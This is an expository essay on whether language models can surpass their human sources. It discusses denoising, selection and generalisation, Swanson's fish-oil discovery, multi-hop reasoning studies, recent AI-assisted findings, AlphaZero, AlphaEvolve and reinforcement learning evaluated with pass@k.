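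Some shared errors come from the public record. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial chatbots nine questions, including some about false beliefs that earlier researchers had found among medical trainees. The chatbots repeated some of the debunked claims. Such errors can be corrected. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, when asked the same questions, rejected false premises about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, although some of the earlier behaviour remained. The medical literature already contained the corrections, so a model could get these questions right by giving more weight to the people who knew better.

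### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cases like this and distinguishes three modes of transcendence. In skill denoising, scattered errors cancel out, as described above. In skill selection, a model answers each question as the relevant specialists would, so it writes about contracts like a lawyer and about codes like a cryptographer. In skill generalisation, it combines what different specialists know to answer a question that none of them could.

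To test these separately, the researchers needed to control exactly what each source knew. They replaced the names in a network of real facts with fictional ones. The resulting world had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They then created simulated experts, each with some correct facts and, in most experiments, some false ones. The experts wrote paragraphs about this invented world, and the researchers trained existing language models on the paragraphs. Because the world was fictional, a model couldn't have learned its facts anywhere else.

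In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than the experts. A model trained on only a few experts did worse, because some false answers could be as common among them as the true one. The experts' errors were independent by design, which is the most favourable case possible.

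Selection requires people to write more about what they know than about what they don't, but their errors need not be independent. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each averages 60 per cent over both subjects. If they write equally often about both, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in their text also scores 60 per cent. But if each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 per cent. It beats them both even at a temperature of 1. The proof that this is impossible doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone writes equally often about everything.

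Abreu and colleagues state the requirement for two sources, a and b, as follows:

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is how well a source does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the source wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In words, the sources that do better on a question must tend to write more of the text about it. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. When there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own areas, the model's accuracy came close to 100 per cent. It dropped when the experts wrote more about other areas.

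How well this works on the real web depends on who writes about each topic. Cunningham points out that the people who write most about conspiracy theories may be the least accurate. Results on popular myths are more encouraging. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four models 50 false statements, such as that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. The models accepted 8 to 24 per cent of them, while psychology students in an earlier study accepted more than half.

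Selection could explain this if most people who write about the 10 per cent myth are debunking it. But Koopman and Zuccon say they can't determine the cause, because companies don't disclose enough about their training data. In addition, every statement in the test was false, so a model that tended to answer "false" would have looked well informed.

The generalisation experiment was the hardest. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. To show the model what such questions look like, the researchers added 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. They then asked it questions that needed facts from two experts.

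The model got 34 per cent right, while a simple strategy of guessing the most common answer of the right type got 20 per cent. It had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so it mostly lacked the ability to connect them. To give it more variety, the researchers reworded the paragraphs about individual facts, which raised the score to 37 per cent. Rewording the two-fact examples made no difference, but adding more of them helped steadily until the researchers ran out.

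Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its score to over 60 per cent. It could first write "Galadron Abyss" and then answer an ordinary question about who governs it. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalisation into selection, since some expert knows the answer to each half of the question. Leading models now routinely write out intermediate steps, so their task is easier than that of the model that had to make the connection without writing anything down.

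The researchers also offer a theory of when a network should learn to combine facts. If a network tends to learn the simplest solution that fits its data, it should learn to combine facts once memorising all the two-fact examples would take more entries than storing the individual facts and a rule for joining them. The experiment had 80,000 examples and only 54,500 facts, yet the model failed on most of the new questions. Either the joining rule is hard for a network to learn, or networks don't tend towards simple solutions as strongly as the theory assumes.

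### How far this can take a model

Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance. A "strong" model beats the best single person over a range of questions. A "super-strong" model beats whoever does best on each question, which is close to beating all the experts together. He thinks imitation can easily produce a strong model by reducing noise and pooling expertise. These two methods can't produce a super-strong model, because the answer that wins a vote and the specialist's answer are both answers that someone already had.

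A model can combine familiar steps to reach a result that none of the people whose text it learned from would have reached. If people get each step of a 50-step calculation right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they complete it without error about once in 200 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts. This advantage requires the right step to be the most common one at every point, so it is greater for long tasks than for tasks that need an unusual idea.

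Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that models can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* concludes that the chess result counts against the idea that models are becoming reasoners, and supports the cultural-technology view. That view describes the chess models well, but the conclusion goes further than the researchers did. An experiment on one mechanism can't show that models have no others, such as reinforcement learning with a checker.

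A model has difficulty outperforming the people it learned from when they all share an error or have said nothing on the subject. One of the 50 myths in Koopman and Zuccon's test is that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. Doctors believed this too, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most ulcers. A model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would have repeated the mistake at a low sampling temperature, and it would have had no better-informed specialists to imitate.

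Of the three modes, only generalisation could have helped such a model, by combining facts that doctors had recorded for other reasons. In a modest real example from Cunningham, GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan although only about 0.02 per cent of its training text was in Catalan, so it could presumably state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. But those facts were already in print in other languages. Abreu and colleagues give cleaner evidence that a model can combine facts when no single source has all of them, but they used an invented world in which every fact was true, each question needed only two facts, and the model had tens of thousands of examples to train on.

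## Joining facts that no one has put together

Abreu and colleagues invented a world so that they could be sure no single source contained both halves of an answer. A real case came from medicine decades earlier. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels close up in the cold and the fingers turn white and numb. He got the idea from reading two unrelated sets of medical articles, without running an experiment, and he called what he found "undiscovered public knowledge".

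### Swanson's fish oil

At the time there were about 1,000 articles on dietary fish oil and about 2,000 on Raynaud's disease. Articles in the first group linked fish oil to changes in how thick the blood is, how readily its platelets clump and how the blood vessels react. Articles in the second group linked the same three things to Raynaud's disease. Researchers now call Swanson's reasoning the ABC model:

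- A (fish oil) affects B (the state of the blood).
- B affects C (Raynaud's disease).
- So A may affect C.

Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud's patients. They concluded in 1988 that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and may delay the spasm in their blood vessels. The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but the result supported Swanson's idea when it could have contradicted it. Gordon and Lindsay later reproduced his discovery with computer searches of the literature (*Toward discovery support systems*, 1996), although they knew which link they were looking for.

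The third step needs the word "may" because chains like this often fail. For example, exercise raises the heart rate, and people with a fast resting heart rate tend to die younger, but exercise doesn't shorten lives. The first fact is about heart rate during exertion, while the second is about heart rate at rest. Other chains fail because the first effect is too small to produce the second, or because something else cancels it.

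Joining facts this way also produces far too many candidate links to test. Suppose the articles about some substance mention 100 intermediate topics, and each of those appears in articles with 500 diseases, genes or other drugs. That gives up to 50,000 candidate links. If 10 of them are worth a trial, a filter that keeps all 10 and removes 99 per cent of the rest still leaves about 500 bad candidates, or 50 for every good one. Generating links is easy, and a system that does only that leaves other people to find the few worth testing.

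### Inferring a fact from scattered documents

A language model trained on medical journals has processed both of Swanson's literatures. It might connect their facts during training, which would store the connection in its weights, or later, when someone asks a question.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the first possibility in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether a model could work out a dangerous fact that had been removed from its training data if hints of it remained elsewhere. In their best-known experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 further on documents giving the distance or direction between real cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the documents included that fact. One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a large circle. A second distance usually narrows the location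 to two points, and a third picks one of them.

The researchers used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. They left out every known city within 2,000 km of the hidden one, so that the model couldn't rely on nearby cities, and they added noise to the distances. Afterwards they asked the model to name each hidden city, without showing it any of the statements or letting it reason in writing. It was right 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also pick out a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

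A plausible explanation is that the model had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other places. Adjusting the weights so that "City 50337" behaves like "Paris" improves thousands of predictions at once, instead of one at a time as memorising the distances would.

In another task, the model was trained on Python programs that each printed an unnamed function's output for one input, such as 6 for 19. It learned to write definitions, such as "divide by three and round down", and to find the input that gave a particular output, though it struggled with more complicated functions. A third task used coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time, so a few documents could not show which coin it was. The models' stated probabilities were inaccurate, but researchers could use them to tell which coin a model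 had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. Training on the evidence had let the model reach a conclusion that it could not reach by reading a sample in the prompt. However, the researchers hadn't tried to get the best possible results from prompting, and they didn't allow written reasoning in this test either.

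These results show that a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. But the tasks were much easier than the fish oil case. Each dataset contained thousands of clues to a few hidden facts and almost nothing else, and the answer was always something the model already had a concept for. Treutlein and colleagues think that models of the time were unlikely to do this with complex real-world facts.

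*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies whether models can use facts from earlier training data to explain examples they see later. It also cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of the data supported than from sources it contradicted. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies how models extend newly learned properties across a category. Models with more pretraining did this better, but larger models did worse when the amount of new data was fixed. Size alone may therefore not help a model generalise from a few new facts.

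### Two-step questions

The second possibility is that the model stores two facts separately and joins them when needed. Researchers test this with two-step questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Writing down the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", makes these questions much easier, as it does with Abreu and colleagues' questions. A model that has to answer immediately must do both steps internally.

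Joining facts internally is difficult for a model because it passes information through its layers in a fixed order. Suppose it stores "John Lennon performed *Imagine*" in layer 20 and "John Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono" in layer 10. If it is asked who the wife of the performer of *Imagine* is, it retrieves Lennon only after it has passed the layer that stores the fact about Ono.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether four models, including GPT-4o, could combine separately learned facts about invented people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the researchers trained the models on both facts and on the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For another 243 pairs, they trained the models only on the separate facts, then asked the combined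 question. The models had learned the facts and answered well when they could write out the steps, but without written steps all four did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in its upper ones, and it still failed to combine them, so the order of the layers isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that a model stores "Hay" in one form when it has to produce the name as an answer and in another when it has to look the name up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internals that fit this explanation. In those studies, the linking name is often present after the first step, but later layers don't use it.

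Two changes helped the model join facts. The first was to give invented people real attributes, such as a favourite programming language, and ask about facts the model had known since pretraining, such as who created that language. Llama knew more than 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones. If it had joined everything it knew, it would have answered about 64 per cent of the combined questions, but it answered about 20 per cent, so it made roughly a third of the possible connections. The second change was to put both invented facts in the same training document, and the model could then often join them.

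This second result is discouraging for anyone hoping that models will find links like Swanson's by themselves, because facts are easiest to join when a person has already put them side by side, and nobody has done that for an undiscovered link. The result also makes apparent successes hard to interpret. A model may seem to reason from Lennon's song to his wife when its training text mentioned the two together. To avoid this problem, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

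In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues controlled the whole of pretraining by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models learned up to 97 per cent of the single facts but could answer only about 1 per cent of questions like "When was Y's closest friend born?" The researchers then added sentences that combined facts about some of the people. The models then answered at most 76 per cent of new two-step questions about those people. For other people, the score stayed at 1 or 2 per cent whatever the researchers tried. The models seem to have learned something about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

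Large models trained on real text do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) It is unlikely that many documents connect the two, and guessing the commonest answer would score below 5 per cent. These are the shares of questions that two models got right without written reasoning:

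| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini's scores come from prompts that included a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which apparently let the model do more internal calculation. Without the count, it scored 46 per cent on two-step questions. Greenblatt warns of a small chance that Gemini was reasoning in text that he couldn't see. On four-step questions, every model he tested scored at or near chance.

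By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond that. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times. In one, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30 per cent of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70 per cent and Sol zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20 per cent.

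Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. His test was informal, but he made up many of the questions himself, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers. He suspects that Astra does better partly because it passes information through some of its layers more than once. That would give the model a second chance to retrieve a fact stored in an early layer, which is the difficulty in the Lennon and Ono example.

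It is not obvious how to reconcile this with Karmim and colleagues' near-zero scores. Their models were far smaller, and they say it remains open whether long natural documents, which mention many related facts together, can have the same effect as their specially written sentences. If so, a model should be best at joining facts about things people write about constantly, like chemical elements and Oscar winners, and worst at joining facts about obscure things, where unnoticed links are more likely to remain.

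Each of these questions also specifies the chain of facts to follow, whereas Swanson had to find the chain from fish oil through blood viscosity himself.

### Joining facts in the prompt

A model with a search tool can fetch the two documents and read them together, so it doesn't have to join the facts in its weights. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes this as the difference between open-book and closed-book questions. In open-book questions, the model is given the documents, usually mixed with irrelevant ones.

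Models join facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them. Llama could answer some of Balesni and colleagues' invented questions immediately, with no extra training, when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of every fact it might need, and once he repeated the problem and the tables, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly without any written reasoning. If a model can also write notes, the order of its layers is not a problem, because each intermediate answer goes back in at the first layer.

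Choosing the documents remains hard. No prompt can hold all of the medical literature, and a search for "Raynaud's disease" in 1985 would not have returned articles about fish oil. To find them, someone had to think of searching for blood viscosity. Even when the knowledge in a model's weights is too vague to give an answer, it can help the model decide where to look. The recent cases in which a model has apparently joined scattered facts used both this knowledge and retrieved documents.

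### Where the information came from in recent cases

The case closest to Swanson's is a historical puzzle. Yale's Beinecke Library holds an unsigned sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William on Lake Superior and back. Mark Humphries, a historian at Canada's Wilfrid Laurier University, had tried for years to find out who drew it. Hundreds of boats took that route every year, so there were thousands of candidates. In November 2026 he reported that he had given OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra images of the book and two ideas of his own, which proved wrong. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*, the model searched public web sources for 22 minutes. It named the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat then in Canada as a British officer, and suggested checking a diary of his that Cleveland State University holds on microfilm.

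Humphries had never heard of Chabot. He ordered scans, and the handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook. In an entry dated June 18, 1808, Chabot wrote "I took a sketch" and described a view of Fort St. Joseph that appears in one of the drawings, according to Humphries' post, which Twitchy's *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery* (2026) reproduces.

A footnote in a 2014 dissertation about families who fled the French Revolution led to the diary. In an interview summarised by RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT за 20 хвилин розгадав історичну загадку віком понад 200 років*, Humphries said that a historian of the fur trade would be unlikely to read such a dissertation, and might overlook the footnote if he did. HeadTopics' *AIが1808年のスケッチブックの作者を特定 歴史学の未来に対する考察* mentions a fur trader's diary, published in 2019, whose author had heard of Chabot's visit to Fort William. That 1808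 visit connects the literature on the families with the literature on the fur trade, but hardly anyone reads both.

The model took Chabot's name from the public record, but the proof that he was the artist came from a manuscript that somebody had to order and read. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man in about 35 minutes without finding the diary, according to the Russian report *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026). That makes a lucky guess less likely. The same report notes that no independent scholar had yet published a review of the attribution and that Yale's catalogue still listed the artist as unknown. Humphries grants that one can call the find better search, but he adds that the model carried out the whole investigation while he fetched the papers.

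Google's co-scientist shows how much depends on what the model is given. The system, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of Gemini to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA that move between bacteria came to be in so many species. These pieces build a protein shell to travel in but lack the tail needed to get into a new cell. After years of work, the group had concluded, but not yet published, that the pieces use tails from different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked this idea first after two days.

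*New Scientist* then reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described the borrowing of tails. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of different species. This was a real step, and the group had needed experiments to establish it. But it was a short step because of the 2023 paper, which came out of the same decade of work that headlines compared with the system's two days. The researchers had also framed the question in a way that pointed towards the answer.

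The September 2026 dispute over an enzyme system is about private information. Reuters reported on September 23 that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover the system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings reached the model that Anthropic used, the result may have been absent from the public record but already known to the Copenhagen group. If they didn't, two teams found the same thing independently, which is common in science. It isn't possible to tell from public sources which happened, because they don't include conversations with a chatbot.

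An expert's surprise at a model's answer is weak evidence that the model has made a new connection. The Erdős solutions of October 2025 were already complete in published papers, and GPT-5 found them there without joining any facts. The experts who had asked had still never seen them before, just as in the other cases.

### Whether a new combination goes beyond the record

Economists have long treated combination as a normal way to invent. Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as pairs of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. A stock of A ideas contains this many pairs:

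A(A − 1) / 2

A hundred ideas can be paired in 4,950 ways, and two hundred in 19,900. Each pair that works becomes a new idea that can be paired with all the others, so the number of possible pairs soon grows faster than anyone can test them. In Weitzman's model, the limit on growth is eventually the effort available to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not the supply of possible ideas.

On this view, saying that a model only recombines existing ideas is not a criticism, because such a model could still add to knowledge for a very long time. The public record contains so many ideas that people have examined only a tiny fraction of the pairs, let alone the triples.

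Someone could reply that this makes combination too easy to count as discovery. A short program can print every pair of topics in a medical index, including "fish oil and Raynaud's disease", without its owner having discovered anything. Weitzman's model supports this reply as much as the other side, because in it the capacity to test and develop ideas is scarce. The model also assumes that inventions arise from pairs of ideas, so it can't be evidence that they do.

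I think both sides are right about different things, and that it is useful to distinguish these cases by how much choosing the system did. Swanson deserves credit because he picked one link out of thousands and gave reasons that persuaded people to test it. GPT-6.2 Astra picked one traveller out of thousands and identified the document that would settle the matter. The co-scientist had less to choose from, since its users had supplied most of the argument. In October 2025, GPT-5 chose well among documents but did not link them.

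A well-chosen combination of published facts can exceed what any expert knows and what the record states. Whether it exceeds what the record implies depends on the subject. In mathematics, a proof needs only valid steps from public premises, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would. Medicine also needs evidence from patients. Everything in print in 1986 was compatible with fish oil doing nothing for people with Raynaud's, and it took a study of 32 patients to show that it had an effect.

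In the sketchbook and co-scientist cases, a person also chose the question. This removed most of the difficulty Swanson faced, because the question fixes one end of the chain and implies that there is something to find. A model that had read everything and could notice links unprompted should regularly find connections like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, without anyone asking about the disease. The laboratory experiments give little reason to expect this from the weights alone, but a developer could have a model work through pairs of literatures deliberately, with search and written notes. The developer would then face Weitzman's problem of deciding which results are worth testing.

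## Producing new results by search and checking

Testing Swanson's idea about fish oil took a clinical trial. In mathematics, programming and board games, a computer can often test an idea in seconds, so a system can afford to produce thousands of bad ideas for every good one. The method is a loop:

1. A model or some other program proposes many candidates.
2. A checker tests each one.
3. The system keeps the candidates that pass, or those that score best.
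4. It builds new candidates from them, or trains the model to produce more like them, and starts again.

Finding the factors of 8051 by trial division is a crude version of this, and it needs no insight.

The checker supplies information that the model couldn't get from its training text. Suppose a model trained on that text is so unsure about a problem that it gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. The −log P penalty from pretraining is then about 10 bits for the right answer. A checker that identifies the right answer removes nearly all of that penalty. If the checker is a laboratory experiment, those 10 bits come from observing the world. If it is a proof checker or the rules of a game, the public record already implied the answer, and checking uses computation to make that information usable.

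Even a perfect checker can only choose among the candidates it receives, so the search fails if correct candidates are so rare that the model never generates one.

### Learning from the rules alone

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program called AlphaZero that learned chess without using any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. AlphaZero starts with random weights and is given only the rules. For any position, its network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

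Before moving, the program simulates many continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet examined much. This search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity (plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large):

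(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part teaches the network to judge positions. The second teaches it to immediately guess the moves it previously had to search for. The next search starts from those better guesses and finds even better moves.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. The finished version played Stockfish 100 times, won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was much better at choosing which positions to examine. During training it also discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most often.

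The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on human games reached a rating of only about 1500. AlphaZero avoided this limit because it learned only from the results of its games, without learning to predict human moves.

Chess is close to an ideal case, though. The rules are short and completely known, a computer can simulate a game perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result. Everything AlphaZero learned follows from the rules. The method also worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. A network that has learned chess cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

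### Evolving programs

Most problems are too large to approach by starting with random moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve instead starts with a language model, which has already learned a lot from what people have written about programming and mathematics.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that runs a program and scores the result. The system takes a program from its database, along with some others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. Google's Gemini models propose a change to the code, and the system makes the change, scores the new program and adds it to the database. A later paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

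AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. According to Google DeepMind (2025), developing that program took 15 mutations.

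*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* says that one sentence in the AlphaEvolve paper makes the result sound broader than it is. The record applies only to methods that also work when each entry is itself a block of numbers, which makes them useful for large matrices. A method of this kind using 48 multiplications was new, so Gemini could not have copied it from its training text. Anyone can check that the method works by multiplying out the formulas.

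Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still gives 48 multiplications as the best known figure and lists a method with 47 as an unsolved problem. It also warns that someone might find one through more computing power alone, without mathematical insight, which would add a fact to human knowledge without adding much understanding.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which ask for the largest or smallest object with some property. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. The researchers could include only problems that a computer can score, so we can infer little about mathematics in general from these figures.

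The language model contributed more than random changes to the code. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used small models, needed millions of their suggestions, and did not improve with larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions and does better with stronger models.

People also contributed a great deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve got valid solutions only after many months of refining their goals and discovering constraints they had not thought to state. People put much of the knowledge behind such a result into the scoring function.

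### Searching for proofs

In Lean, a system can search for a proof one step at a time. Lean shows a goal, which is the statement still to be proved. Each step either fails or replaces the goal with others that are hopefully simpler. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the system can begin by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b. It must then find a whole number that gives 2a + 2b when doubled. If it proposes ab, Lean rejects the next step, but if it proposes a + b, Lean accepts the proof.

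Checking every step greatly reduces the search. If a model suggests ten options for each step of a 20-step proof, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. If Lean immediately rejects eight of the ten each time, about a million remain. Developers can then train the model on the proofs it finds, much as AlphaZero learns from its own games. But a chess player has only a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any formula or intermediate result, and the model may never suggest the useful one.

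Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement even if nobody fully understands the proof. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means.

### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that models can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

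The argument is that nobody can teach a system what nobody knows, so it has to try things that people have not tried. It also needs something other than human opinion to tell whether they worked. If people score the attempts, they will give a low score to a good strategy that they don't recognise as good. AlphaZero could explore freely and got its feedback from the rules of the game, whereas pretraining on human text provides neither exploration nor feedback of that kind.

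A good objection to the view that every discovery needs new contact with the world is that people haven't exhausted the data they already have. Brahe's journal contained the data needed to work out the orbit of Mars. A system with better mathematics than ours could presumably find much more in existing data, and it could sometimes replace an experiment with a simulation based on known physics. The objection is weaker against the need for exploration and feedback in general, because analyzing old data also involves trying hypotheses and checking them, as Kepler did when he tried several shapes for the orbit before settling on the ellipse.

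It is also unclear how far AlphaZero's success extends beyond games. According to The Decoder, Silver and Sutton think the technical ingredients already exist, including simulated environments and suitable algorithms. But AlphaZero could play millions of games in a few hours because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Nobody can simulate the human body that well, and a clinical trial takes years.

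Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. One investor, the British state fund Sovereign AI (2026), says the company wants to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. According to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, Silver has said that if the company succeeds, its law would explain all intelligence as Darwin's explained all life. The investment shows that some investors find the argument plausible, but it isn't evidence that the method will work outside games.

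### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers already use a form of this method on language models, by training them on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight. A checker gives a solution a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the group, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

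A = (r − r̄) / σ

Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although it most needs to learn from problems it can't solve.

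This has led to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Researchers usually study it with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60 per cent, the training may have added no new solution, since the model could already produce one. But someone who asks only once is now much more likely to get a right answer.

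The importance of the change depends on whether there is a checker. With a checker, training reduces the average number of attempts needed to find a right answer from 1,000 to fewer than two. Without one, nothing identifies the untrained model's right answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models won when each had one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when each had many. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. A later experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, shows the same pattern. These are the shares of 500 mathematics problems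 that a smaller model solved:

| Attempts allowed | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

Yue and colleagues found that the original models could also solve nearly every problem the trained models solved. On the two problems they checked, the original model was quite likely to write the trained model's solutions. To see whether the original models were just guessing final answers, they read the solutions to 25 hard problems that one of these models had answered correctly, and found a valid solution to 24 of them. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger model extended the range of problems the small model could solve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the original model, but left open whether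 much more reinforcement learning would exceed those limits.

One reply, associated with a 2025 project called ProRL, is that the training runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

Chen and colleagues reply that pass@256 is a poor way to detect new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success at least once in 256 is already almost 100 per cent, so further training on that problem can't raise the score. But that training can make the model's solutions less varied, which lowers the score on other problems. In their experiment, the last three-quarters of training raised single-attempt accuracy on two harder sets of problems only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

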